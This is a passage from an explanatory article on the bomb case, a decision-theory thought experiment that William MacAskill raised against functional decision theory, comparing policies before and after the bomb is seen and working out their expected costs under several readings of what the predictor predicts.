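# Judging the Bomb Case Before or After the Bomb Is Seen: Policy Comparison and Functional Decision Theory

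## The bomb case and the dispute over how to score it

The bomb case is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose when the result depends partly on facts outside her control. William MacAskill devised it in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) as an objection to functional decision theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had proposed that theory in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a rival to the two standard theories of rational choice. In the bomb case, an agent who follows functional decision theory burns to death to avoid paying $100. Many defenders of the theory accept that description but deny that it counts against the theory.

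### The case

An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left holds a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, once simulated the agent to find out which box she would choose. The predictor would put a bomb in Left if it predicted that she would take Right, and would otherwise leave Left empty. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. According to a note beside the boxes, the prediction was Right, so Left contains a bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life and knows that she will never meet anyone again or make another choice that somebody has predicted.

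| | Prediction was Left, so Left is empty | Prediction was Right, so Left holds a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes Left | She lives and pays nothing | She burns to death |
| Agent takes Right | She lives and pays $100 | She lives and pays $100 |

Each of the case's elaborate details rules out a way of avoiding the choice. The boxes are open, so the agent cannot take Left hoping that it is empty, and the bomb is sure to kill her, so she cannot hope for a dud. The note explains why the bomb is there, so she need not suspect another cause. (One commenter on MacAskill's essay called the note set-dressing, since glass windows in the boxes would do as well.) The fee is small and her life is happy, so losing her life is clearly worse than paying the fee.

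The predictor is dead, the agent is alone, and there will be no later encounters. So if taking Left is rational, the reason cannot be that it builds a reputation or serves as practice. Reputation often gives people good reason to carry out a policy that harms them, because others learn what to expect of them and behave differently next time. The agent also cannot influence the prediction in any ordinary causal way, since the predictor made it long ago.

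The case specifies a simulation because, on MacAskill's reading, functional decision theory gives a prediction special weight only if the predictor's method involves something like the agent's own reasoning. A predictor who simulates the agent plainly meets this condition, while one who goes by nationality, because Scots tend to choose one way and the English another, does not. The error rate has to be tiny so that being willing to take Left looks as attractive as possible beforehand. It cannot be zero, because an agent who would take Left on seeing a bomb would then never see one, and the case could not arise for her.

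### Newcomb's problem and three theories

The case descends from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares set the predictor's accuracy at 99 percent.

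Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the act's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability that the opaque box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. The agent's act cannot change p, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent usually gets only $1,000. Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers end up richer, but reply that the problem rewards irrationality.

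According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, treating the act itself as evidence about the outcome. If she learns that she is about to one-box, she can infer that the opaque box is probably full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing is worth only $11,000, since it gives her a 1 percent chance of $1,001,000 and a 99 percent chance of $1,000. The EDT agent therefore one-boxes. Critics object that she is choosing an act that indicates a good outcome when she should be trying to cause one.

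Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends one-boxing, but for a different reason. An FDT agent treats her choice as the output of a decision procedure, a function that turns beliefs and goals into acts. She asks which output would have the best results if it occurred everywhere the function is computed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working on the same sum. Neither calculator affects the other, but it would be odd to imagine one giving a different answer while the other's answer stayed the same. So when the agent considers two-boxing, she also imagines that the model two-boxes and that the opaque box is probably empty. Her expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as under EDT.

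EDT and FDT disagree when a correlation has nothing to do with prediction. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent who follows the standard version of EDT gives up smoking, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion does not model anybody's decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a difficulty for FDT. A function's output on a given input is logically fixed, and they have no full account of how to reason about what would follow if it were different.

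They write the three theories in a common notation. Let V be the value of the outcome, x what the agent has observed, and a the act under consideration. The operator "do", which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets a variable to some value and changes only what lies downstream of it. Leaving out the symbols for the agent's model of the world, the quantities to maximise are:

- EDT: E(V | observation = x, act = a)
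- CDT: E(V | observation = x, do(act = a))
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(x) = a))

How the agent uses her observation x matters a good deal in the bomb case. Under EDT and CDT, she conditions on x, so she discards every possibility that conflicts with what she has seen. Under FDT, x is only the input to her decision function. She chooses the function's output for x, but still gives weight to situations in which she never observes x.

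A variant of Newcomb's problem due to Gary Drescher brings this out, unlike the original, in which the agent sees nothing relevant before she chooses. Both boxes are now transparent, and the predictor has put in the million only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If she does see both full, the CDT agent takes both, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. So does the EDT agent, because she already knows that the million is there and her act can bring no further news about it. The FDT agent takes only the box with the million. If her response to full boxes is to one-box, she has a 99 percent chance of finding both full and collecting the million, and otherwise she takes the $1,000, so her expected payoff is $990,010. If her response is to two-box, her expected payoff is $11,000. Wolfgang Schwarz finds FDT's recommendation insane in *On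 Functional Decision Theory* (2018), which explains why he recommended major revisions when he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He points out that the agent can see the million, and that under FDT this fact is irrelevant.

### What each agent does with the bomb

The bomb case has the structure of transparent Newcomb, with death in place of a missed fortune, but the argument for CDT differs. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better by $1,000 on either prediction, so the CDT agent does not need to know what the predictor did. In the bomb case, neither act is better on both predictions, because taking Left saves the agent $100 if the Left box is empty but kills her if it holds the bomb. The CDT agent takes Right because she can see the bomb and nothing she does now will remove it, so she must either die or pay $100.

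The EDT agent also takes Right. If the boxes were closed, choosing Left would be excellent evidence that Left was safe. But she has seen the bomb, so she already knows that Left isn't safe, and choosing it would only be evidence that she is about to burn.

An FDT agent asks what would follow if her procedure returned "Left" when she sees a bomb in Left. The simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, so the predictor would have put no bomb there, and she would live and keep her $100. If the procedure returned "Right", the simulation would have done the same, the predictor would have put a bomb in Left, and she would pay $100 to take Right. If she minds a 10^-24 chance of death less than a nearly certain loss of $100, "Left" is the better output, so she takes Left even though she sees the bomb there.

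This reasoning assumes that the predictor predicted what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, which MacAskill's wording leaves open. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) restates the case with that assumption made explicit and drops the note and the simulation as unnecessary. FDT still leads to Left in this version.

### From acts to policies

An agent's "response to a bomb" describes what she does on more than one occasion. An act is what she does on one occasion, here taking Left or taking Right. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each thing she might observe, such as "Left if the box is empty, Right if it holds a bomb". Two possible observations and two acts make four policies, but nobody defends the two in which the agent pays $100 to take Right when Left is free and empty. The remaining two policies belong to the Left-taker, who takes Left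 whether or not she sees a bomb in it, and the Right-taker, who takes Right when she sees a bomb in Left and takes Left when it is empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT with equations for choosing acts, but they say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses among policies. They add that the difference does not affect the problems in their paper. The idea is easiest to see in updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT that Wei Dai first described in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A UDT agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to her prior, the probabilities she starts with before observing anything, and then follows it whatever she observes.

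Dai's first version chose one response at a time, and he later replaced it with one that chooses the whole policy at once. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the reason with a coin toss. The agent sees the result and asks for either $10 or $20, but she gets nothing unless a simulation of her, shown the other side of the coin, gives the same answer. If she chooses her response to heads separately, she has to guess what she would say to tails, and if she guesses "$10" she will say "$10" too. If she chooses both responses together, she picks "$20" for both. In the bomb case the two methods agree, as long as the agent can count on herself to take Left when it is empty.

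Abram Demski, a defender of FDT who commented at length on MacAskill's essay, regards UDT as the more concrete illustration of what matters in the dispute. Under UDT, the claim that such agents do best means that their policy has the highest expected utility according to the prior. If a problem has one agent and known probabilities, one can find that policy by listing the options, following each through the possible predictions and comparing their average utilities, without a theory of logically impossible suppositions.

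### Two moments at which to keep score

MacAskill bases his objection to FDT on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in, and certain what each act will bring, should take the act with the best result. Expected utility is a tool for handling uncertainty, and the agent in the bomb case has none. An agent who takes Left accepts an outcome she knows is far worse than the one she could have for $100, and MacAskill finds this recommendation less plausible than anything CDT or EDT implies in their own worst cases. One might object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact, but he replies that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would support the same conclusion. Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out leaving the $1,000 behind in transparent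 Newcomb.

In its simplest form, the defence appeals to frequency. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) argues that an agent whose theory makes her take Left will virtually never be in the situation MacAskill describes. The predictor predicts her choice correctly in all but one of every trillion trillion cases, and in those cases Left is empty and she survives without paying. An agent who takes Right finds a bomb in Left and pays almost every time.

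The two arguments judge the agent at different moments. An ex ante judgement uses the probabilities that hold before she sees what is in the box, while an ex post judgement is made after she has seen it and, in this case, knows what each act would bring. Ex ante, the Left-taker can expect to pay nothing, with a tiny risk of death, and the Right-taker can expect to lose $100. Ex post, with a bomb in the box, the Left-taker will die and the Right-taker will lose $100. Both calculations are correct, and each side can say that its own agent does better. Schwarz makes the same observation about transparent Newcomb, where an agent who already sees the million gains $1,000 by following CDT, even though FDT agents see a million far more often.

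Demski traces the disagreement to the way MacAskill tells the story. MacAskill describes an agent who has already looked in the box and seen the bomb, but he also gives the predictor's error rate, which concerns the chances before she looked. Demski thinks that including those chances gives readers a reason to evaluate her choice by them. MacAskill sees no reason to consult them once she knows where the bomb is. The dispute is over whether to score the choice from before or after she looks.

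## The expected cost of each policy

To compare the policies, one has to multiply each loss by its probability, because a likely small gain can be outweighed by an unlikely loss that is big enough. Left-takers almost never meet a bomb. In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski puts the odds at a trillion trillion to one that a follower of FDT does better than a follower of CDT or EDT. But the gain is $100 and the loss is a painful death, so these odds alone don't show that taking Left is the better policy.

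### Four policies

Let e be the predictor's error rate and D the loss from death in dollars. Suppose the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb and is equally reliable about every kind of agent. The expected costs can differ if it forecasts something else.

A Left-taker finds a bomb only if the predictor has made a mistake, which happens with probability e. In that case she takes Left and dies. Otherwise the Left box is empty and she pays nothing, so her expected cost is eD.

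A Right-taker finds a bomb whenever the predictor predicts her choice correctly, which happens with probability 1 − e, and she pays $100 to avoid it. If the predictor errs, Left is empty and she takes it for free. Her expected cost is (1 − e) × $100.

The table adds the two policies that nobody defends, in which the agent pays for Right even when Left is empty.

| Policy | Chance of finding a bomb | Cost if there is a bomb | Cost if Left is empty | Expected cost |
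|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-taker | e | D | $0 | eD |
| Right-taker | 1 − e | $100 | $0 | (1 − e) × $100 |
| Always Right | 1 − e | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Left from a bomb, Right from an empty box | e | D | $100 | eD + (1 − e) × $100 |

An agent who pays $100 to avoid an empty box gains nothing, because the predictor considered only her response to a bomb, so paying here does not make a bomb any less likely. An agent who always takes Right does worse than the Right-taker by e × $100. In MacAskill's case that is only 10^-22 dollars, because she rarely finds the box empty. An agent who takes Left when she sees a bomb and Right when she sees an empty box does worse than the Left-taker by almost $100.

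One commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* compares three of these policies for a predictor who never errs, and calls the Right-taker's policy the worst. That is a mistake under the present assumptions, because the Right-taker and the agent who always takes Right both lose exactly $100 if e is zero, and the Right-taker does slightly better if e is above zero.

### The break-even points

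The Left-taker's policy is the cheaper one when eD is less than (1 − e) × 100. Solving for D gives

D < 100 × (1 − e) / e

With e at 10^-24, the right-hand side is $100 short of 10^26 dollars, or a hundred trillion trillion. The Left-taker has the better policy unless her death is a loss greater than that. Solving for e gives

e < 100 / (100 + D)

If D is $10 million, the break-even error rate is 1 in 100,001. It would be 1 in 100,000 if the Right-taker always paid the $100, but she keeps it whenever the predictor wrongly leaves Left empty.

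For an agent who values her life at $10 million, the error rate in MacAskill's case is about 10^19 times smaller than it needs to be for taking Left to have the lower expected cost. Even if the predictor made one mistake in a million, the Left-taker's expected cost would be $10 and the Right-taker's would be $99.9999.

### A price for small risks

The figure of $10 million is in line with the "value of a statistical life" that governments use to decide how much to spend on safer roads or cleaner air. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures that took effect in March 2026, sets this value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

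With D at $14.2 million, the break-even error rate is 1 in 142,001. At MacAskill's error rate, the Left-taker's expected cost is 1.42 × 10^-17 dollars, and the Right-taker's is almost exactly $100. An agent would have to value her life at about seven quintillion times the official figure for the Right-taker's policy to be cheaper. A defender of FDT in the comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* values a life at $10 trillion, which still gives Left an expected cost of only a hundred-billionth of a dollar.

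Official values like the $14.2 million figure are based on what individuals are willing to pay to reduce their risk of dying, according to HHS's *Standard RIA Values 2025* (2025), a reference sheet from the US health department. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. Nobody would accept $14.2 million in return for certain death, but this is consistent with the figure. A person can put that price on small risks and still refuse any sum for certain death, not least because she couldn't use the money afterwards.

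This makes the official value suitable for the ex ante comparison, in which the Left-taker faces a tiny risk. It would be unsuitable for measuring what she loses by taking Left once she has seen the bomb. Even the ex ante calculation assumes that the price people would pay to remove a risk keeps shrinking in proportion to the risk, because nobody has observed people paying to remove a risk of 10^-24. Expected utility theory implies this, but people's actual behaviour may not match it.

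Another commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* asks what the last person in the universe would use money for. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* replaces the fee with a glitter bomb in the Right box, which takes the agent several hours to clean up. This doesn't change the mathematics, because the comparison depends only on how many times worse death is than the smaller loss. At MacAskill's error rate, the Left-taker's policy is better if death is less than about 10^24 times as bad as the fee or the cleaning. At the official value, death is 142,000 times as bad as losing $100.

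### If death has no price

Some readers will refuse to give D a finite value. If death is infinitely bad, eD is infinite for every e above zero, so taking Right is the better policy. An FDT agent with these values would take Right, as CDT and EDT agents do, and the bomb case would no longer be an objection to FDT. One commenter on the 2021 defence asks in what sense someone with such preferences could be wrong about them. People sometimes argue that irregular preferences leave a person open to a series of bets that is sure to lose her money, but the commenter finds that much less alarming than death or torture.

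If death counts as an infinite loss, nearly every option has an infinite expected cost, because nearly everything a person can do carries some chance of death. The theory can then no longer rank those options. The usual axioms of expected utility exclude such preferences, since the axiom of Continuity requires an agent to risk even the worst outcome for a better one if the odds are good enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* grants that many people find this unreasonable, because they think they would accept no chance of death, however small, for a chance to win $10. But the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite the small risk from traffic.

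An agent can give avoiding death absolute priority without using infinities. She first chooses whatever makes her death least likely, and considers money only when two options are equally safe. If the bomb is the only danger in her life, this rule favours the Right-taker's policy, since a Right-taker never burns. But a risk of 10^-24 is so small that almost any other danger outweighs it. If the alternative is the glitter bomb, she would have to ask whether cleaning the ceiling on a stepladder is more dangerous than whatever she would do instead, and the answer would affect her chances of survival far more than the predictor's error rate. If she can spend money, she would also have to consider that the $100 she saves by taking Left could buy a smoke alarm. So absolute priority for survival does not reliably favour the Right-taker's policy, and may well favour the Left-taker's.

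An agent might instead hold that death and inconvenience are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be weighed on a common scale. Then D has no defined value, and the formulas can't be used to compare the policies. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, the imagined agent is briefly tempted by this view in front of the bomb. She then admits that she doesn't believe it, because she would have been happy with her policy if she had been luckier. The essay suggests that readers who do believe it replace death with a less terrible outcome.

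### A fine instead of a bomb

A commenter on MacAskill's essay had already proposed such a substitution, replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and perhaps raising the error rate too. In the version used here, the error rate is 1 percent. Left holds the fine if the predictor forecast that the agent would take Right on seeing it there, and is otherwise empty. Right still costs $100. If 1,000 Left-takers and 1,000 Right-takers face this choice, and the predictor makes exactly the expected number of mistakes, the results are as follows.

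| | 1,000 Left-takers | 1,000 Right-takers |
|---|---|---|
| Number who see the fine | 10 | 990 |
| Loss for each who sees it | $1,000 | $100 |
| Number who find Left empty and pay nothing | 990 | 10 |
| Total loss | $10,000 | $99,000 |
| Average loss | $10 | $99 |

Left-takers lose about a tenth as much on average as Right-takers. But among the people who see the fine, each Left-taker loses $900 more than each Right-taker. The first comparison includes the 990 Left-takers and 10 Right-takers who found Left empty, and the second leaves them out. Which comparison bears on rational choice is a separate question.

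The break-even error rate is 100/1,100, or 1 in 11, so a predictor with 91 percent accuracy is good enough to make the Left-taker's policy cheaper. This version doesn't rely on infinite losses or unimaginably small numbers, and the ex ante and ex post judgements still conflict. An agent who sees the fine and follows Guaranteed Payoffs will pay the $100, while an FDT agent will accept the $1,000 fine.

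Another commenter, writing under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, built a similar case with only money at stake, in which an agent who follows FDT loses $1,000 when she could lose $100. The commenter left death out of the case because some people claim to be infinitely averse to it but do not live that way. This commenter was arguing against FDT and the person who proposed the $1,000 fine was defending it, but both thought that smaller stakes would make the dispute clearer.

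### Whose error rate?

So far e has been the same for every kind of agent. MacAskill gives the predictor one failure rate and does not say whether it holds for each kind or only on average. The Left-taker's expected cost depends on how often the predictor is wrong about Left-takers. If the predictor is excellent on average but poor at recognising Left-takers, her expected cost may be very high.

Write e_L for the error rate among Left-takers, e_R for the rate among Right-takers, and q for the share of Left-takers among all the agents whose choices the predictor forecasts. Leaving aside the two wasteful policies, the average error rate is

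average = q × e_L + (1 − q) × e_R

Neither term can be negative, so q × e_L is at most the average, and e_L is at most the average divided by q. An average of 10^-24 therefore guarantees only that the error rate among Left-takers is at most 10^-24/q. With separate error rates, the Left-taker's policy is cheaper exactly when e_L × D < (1 − e_R) × 100.

Suppose that, in the fine version, the predictor deals with 990 Right-takers and 10 Left-takers and forecasts "Right" for everybody without looking at them. It is wrong about 10 people in 1,000, so its average error rate is still 1 percent. But every Left-taker now finds the fine and pays $1,000, while every Right-taker pays $100. The Left-taker's policy therefore costs ten times as much as the Right-taker's, where before it cost a tenth as much.

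In the original case, the average error rate is so low that the gap between it and the Left-taker's own error rate matters much less. With D at $14.2 million, the average alone guarantees that the Left-taker's policy is cheaper as long as q is above roughly 1.4 × 10^-19, or one Left-taker in seven quintillion agents. The guarantee fails only if Left-takers are rarer than that, or if the stated rate comes from a population that contains none, since a perfect record with Right-takers is no evidence about how the predictor would treat anyone else. If the predictor forecasts the choices of a million people and one of them is a Left-taker, its error rate for her is at most 10^-18.

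The defenders usually take the stronger assumption for granted. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* counts correct predictions about a Left-taker in its frequency argument, which assumes that the predictor's general failure rate applies to her. The 2026 restatement says that the predictor has this failure rate "in this situation", meaning the choice in front of a visible bomb. That wording still covers both Left-takers and Right-takers, so a predictor who always forecasts "Right" would satisfy it if Left-takers were rare enough.

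MacAskill's simulation gives a better reason to accept the assumption. A predictor who copies the agent's reasoning and watches the result should be about as accurate with Left-takers as with Right-takers, because errors in the copy would not obviously favour either answer. A predictor who relies on what most people do need not be equally accurate about both. A commenter on the 2021 defence makes the related point that a predictor can be nearly perfect "by some measures" even if its forecast does not depend on the agent's decision at all. For the policy comparison to work, the case should specify that the predictor errs about Left-takers once in a trillion trillion times.

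### The $100 button

The commenter who suggested the fine thinks MacAskill's bomb case seems so damaging to FDT because it exploits a bias about tiny risks of terrible outcomes. To support this, the commenter describes a button that gives $100 to anyone who presses it but has a 10^-24 chance of burning that person to death, and expects that most people would not press it.

The button offers nearly the same gamble as taking Left instead of Right, judged before the bomb is seen. Pressing it is worth $100 minus 10^-24 × D, so a person should press it if D is below 10^26 dollars. Anyone who would cross a street for a dropped $10 bill accepts a far greater risk for a tenth of the money. If the same person won't press the button, her choices are inconsistent, at least if she believes what she has been told about it.

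The commenter offers no data on how many people would refuse, but research on risk makes the guess plausible. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* describes a finding that when a hazard stirs strong emotions, the amount most people will pay to avoid it hardly varies with its probability. Sunstein (2002), in the *Yale Law Journal*, reports the same pattern. Burning to death is such a hazard, and people who react to its horror and largely ignore the odds would treat a probability of 10^-24 much as they treat one in a thousand.

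However, a sensible person would doubt the stated odds, so reluctance to press is not clear evidence of bias. Suppose she thinks there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the person offering the button is lying, and that if so the real risk is 1 in 100. Her overall risk of death is then at least 1 in 100,000. If her life is valued at $14.2 million, her expected loss is at least $142, and she should leave the button alone. No ordinary evidence could make anyone confident of a probability as low as 10^-24. One participant in the discussion of the 2021 defence makes the same point about the predictor, and would therefore take Right in practice. A test for bias would need people who fully accept the stated odds and still refuse.

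Even if the bias is real, it can explain only part of the reaction to the bomb case. It could make readers reluctant to adopt the Left-taker's policy before they look in the box, when the danger is still remote. It may also explain why the example is much more vivid than transparent Newcomb, where the agent only forgoes $1,000. But MacAskill asks about an agent who has seen the bomb and will certainly die if she takes Left, so a person who objects to her taking Left is not exaggerating a small probability.

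A CDT agent can reject FDT's advice without any bias about tiny risks. If she values her life at $14.2 million and accepts the stated odds, she presses the button, because the expected benefit is almost exactly $100. She still takes Right when she sees the bomb. A reader who thinks it foolish to accept the $1,000 fine when $100 would avoid it isn't showing that bias either, since in that version nobody dies and the error rate is an ordinary 1 percent.

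## What exactly the predictor predicts

The cost formulas depend on an assumption that MacAskill never states, namely that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the predictor runs a simulation "of you" and watches what it does. The boxes are open, so a simulated agent standing in front of them must see something in Left, but MacAskill doesn't specify whether she sees a bomb or an empty box. Since an agent may respond differently to the two, "what she would choose" has at least three meanings:

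- On the bomb reading, the predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing a bomb in Left.
- On the empty-box reading, it forecasts what she would do on seeing Left empty.
- On the actual-choice reading, it forecasts what she will in fact do, given whatever it ends up showing her.

On all three readings, the predictor puts a bomb in Left if it forecasts Right, and its forecast is wrong with probability e. A Left-taker does the same thing whatever she sees, so her expected cost is always eD. The Right-taker's expected cost can be anywhere from almost $100 to almost nothing.

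### If the simulated agent sees an empty box

Left-takers and Right-takers both take Left when it is empty. On the empty-box reading, the predictor therefore correctly forecasts Left for either agent with probability 1 − e and leaves the box empty. With probability e, it wrongly forecasts Right and puts in a bomb. The two agents meet a bomb equally often and differ only in what they do next. The Left-taker dies, for an expected loss of eD, while the Right-taker pays the fee, for an expected loss of e × $100.

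At MacAskill's error rate, with death valued at $14.2 million, the Left-taker's expected cost is 1.42 × 10^-17 dollars and the Right-taker's is 10^-22 dollars, which is 142,000 times smaller. The Right-taker's policy is cheaper at any error rate above zero, provided that death is worse than losing $100. In the version with a $1,000 fine and a 1 percent error rate, 10 out of 1,000 agents of either kind would see the fine. The Left-takers would lose $10,000 in total and the Right-takers $1,000.

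On this reading, the ex ante comparison itself favours taking Right when there is a bomb in Left. Wei Dai, who first described UDT, raised this possibility in response to MacAskill. An agent who sees a bomb can infer that the predictor has made one of its very rare mistakes. Her response to the bomb did not affect the prediction, so she gains nothing by being willing to take Left and burn. UDT therefore tells her to take Right, as CDT does, and the case is no longer an objection to UDT or FDT. The defenders' frequency argument also loses its force, because agents who would take Right on seeing a bomb avoid one just as reliably as agents who would take Left. Only agents who would pay $100 to take Right even when Left is empty are likely to find a bomb.

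In the comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, one participant asks whether the simulated agent sees the bomb, and says that if she doesn't, the real agent can take Right. Heighn, who wrote the post, replies that Left is still correct, because the agent's decision procedure would still "force" the predictor to forecast Left. But the procedure of an agent who takes Right on seeing the bomb would also lead to that forecast, since she too takes Left when it is empty. Another commenter explains the point with Yudkowsky and Soares's calculator analogy, noting that two calculators of the same type need not show the same result if people press different buttons.

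An agent might not know which situation the predictor simulated. Let r be the probability that the simulated agent saw a bomb, and 1 − r the probability that she saw an empty box. The Left-taker's expected cost is still eD, and the Right-taker's is

r × (1 − e) × $100 + (1 − r) × e × $100

If death is valued at $14.2 million, the Left-taker's policy costs less whenever r is above about 1.4 × 10^-19. The ex ante comparison therefore favours Left unless the agent is almost certain that the forecast concerned an empty box. A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* thought instead that the real agent should take Right if there were more than a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor wrote the note after the simulation, so that the simulated agent never saw it. The commenter later withdrew the analysis for a different reason, but the verdict was wrong by the ex ante calculation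 anyway. A one-in-a-million chance lowers the Right-taker's expected cost only from about $100 to about $99.9999, which is still far more than the Left-taker's.

### If the forecast is of her actual choice

People usually take a prediction of someone's choice to be about what she will actually do. In the bomb case this is a problem because the prediction determines what the agent sees, which may determine what she does. The predictor needs a prediction that will still be true after the predictor acts on it.

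Only a forecast of Left will come true for a Left-taker, but either forecast will come true for a Right-taker. If the predictor forecasts Left, it leaves the box empty and she takes Left. If it forecasts Right, it puts in a bomb and she takes Right. Because the predictor cannot be wrong about her, we can't use its error rate to work out how often she finds a bomb. If b is the probability that she does, her expected cost is b × $100, which could be anywhere from $0 to $100. The Left-taker's policy is cheaper if b is greater than eD/100. This threshold is about 1.4 × 10^-19 at MacAskill's error rate and 1 in 10 in the version with the fine.

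The value of b depends on what the predictor does when both forecasts would come true. Suppose it tries them in a fixed order and acts on the first that would come true. If it first simulates the Right-taker facing a bomb, she always gets a bomb and always pays, much as on the bomb reading. If it first simulates her facing an empty box, she never pays. A defender of FDT in the comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* complains that the case is incomplete for this reason. The defender would have a reason to take Left on seeing a bomb only if the predictor were "trigger-happy", placing a bomb at the slightest opportunity. If it placed bombs only for people who insist on taking Right even from an empty box, being willing to burn would not help.

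Another participant in that discussion imagines an agent called ObeyBot, which always does what the predictor predicted, whatever the consequences. A random number generator would have a perfect record of predicting ObeyBots. On the actual-choice reading, a Right-taker does exactly what an ObeyBot would do, though out of ordinary prudence, so any predictor would have a perfect record with a population of Right-takers too.

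The same commenter's SpiteBot does the reverse and makes every forecast false. In the bomb case, it takes Left when Left holds a bomb and Right when Left is empty. No predictor can be right about SpiteBot on the actual-choice reading, so an error rate of 10^-24 cannot hold for every possible agent. Either the rate doesn't apply to SpiteBot, or the predictor never offers it the boxes.

The expected costs of the four policies are as follows.

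| Policy | Bomb reading | Empty-box reading | Actual-choice reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-taker | eD | eD | eD |
| Right-taker | (1 − e) × $100 | e × $100 | b × $100, with b unknown |
| Always Right | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Left from a bomb, Right from an empty box | eD + (1 − e) × $100 | (1 − e)D + e × $100 | Inconsistent with e |

The last policy is only wasteful on the bomb reading but disastrous on the empty-box reading. There the predictor correctly predicts that the agent would refuse an empty box, so it puts a bomb in the box, and she then takes the box with the bomb in it.

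### Eight policies for an agent who reads a note

The agent in MacAskill's case also sees whether the predictor has left a note. In 2025, a commenter on Heighn's post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argued that this changes FDT's advice. The agent may find no note, a note with a prediction of Left, or a note with a prediction of Right. She can respond to each in two ways, so she has eight policies, whereas the commenter counts only two in a case without notes. The commenter accuses MacAskill of working out FDT's advice for the case without notes and then criticising the theory as if it gave the same advice in the case with them.

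One of the eight policies is to take Left if there is no note, and otherwise to do the opposite of what the note forecasts. Let p be the probability that the predictor leaves a note, and t the probability that a note, if there is one, is truthful. Whenever an agent with this policy reads a truthful note, she makes the forecast false. The predictor must therefore be wrong about her with probability at least p × t. If its error rate can't exceed 10^-24, neither can p × t, so truthful notes must be extremely rare.

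The commenter concludes that FDT tells the agent to take Right if she reads a note forecasting Right, since that note announces a bomb in Left. If the note forecasts Left, on this analysis, she should believe it and take Left only if the chance that it is false is below $100/D, which is 1 in 142,000 when death is counted as a loss of $14.2 million.

The inference about truthful notes is valid if the limit on errors applies to every possible policy, including one designed to defeat the predictor. MacAskill gives a failure rate but doesn't say that it applies to every policy. A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* had already listed three things the rate could be: a record of past predictions, an average over an assumed mix of agents, or an upper limit for every possible scenario. The commenter ruled out the upper limit because some agents would defy any forecast. If the rate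 is an average, and a share s of the agents are contrarians, then only s × p × t has to stay below 10^-24. If there are no contrarians, the predictor can leave a truthful note every time.

The inference also requires the note's forecast to be about what the agent will do after reading that note. It therefore fails on the bomb reading, where the predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing a bomb and a note forecasting Right. The predictor leaves the bomb and that note if she would take Right, and an empty box with a note forecasting Left if she would take Left. The contrarian would take Left on seeing the bomb, so the predictor correctly forecasts Left and leaves a truthful note. She then takes Right, contrary to the note, which costs her $100. The forecast is still correct because it was about her response to a bomb. A predictor of this kind can leave a truthful note every time and still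 err about each of the eight policies only once in a trillion trillion times.

Another participant in the 2025 exchange says the note could mean two things. If it means that the predictor expects the agent to take Right whatever note she sees, the participant would conclude that the predictor is malfunctioning and take Right. If it means that the predictor expects her to take Right when told that Left holds a bomb, the participant would take Left, to influence the predictor's forecast for that situation.

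Even if truthful notes are rare, it doesn't follow that FDT recommends Right. If notes are no more common than errors, the predictor could be wrong every time it leaves a note and still have an overall error rate of 10^-24. The agent's willingness to take Left would then not prevent bombs on those occasions, and paying to take Right would be the better policy. But if the predictor forecasts her response to the note, and is as accurate then as at other times, the ex ante case for taking Left still holds. The commenter's analysis also makes the agent depend on the note to learn what is in the box, whereas in MacAskill's case she can look.

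### Straight and counterfactual predictors

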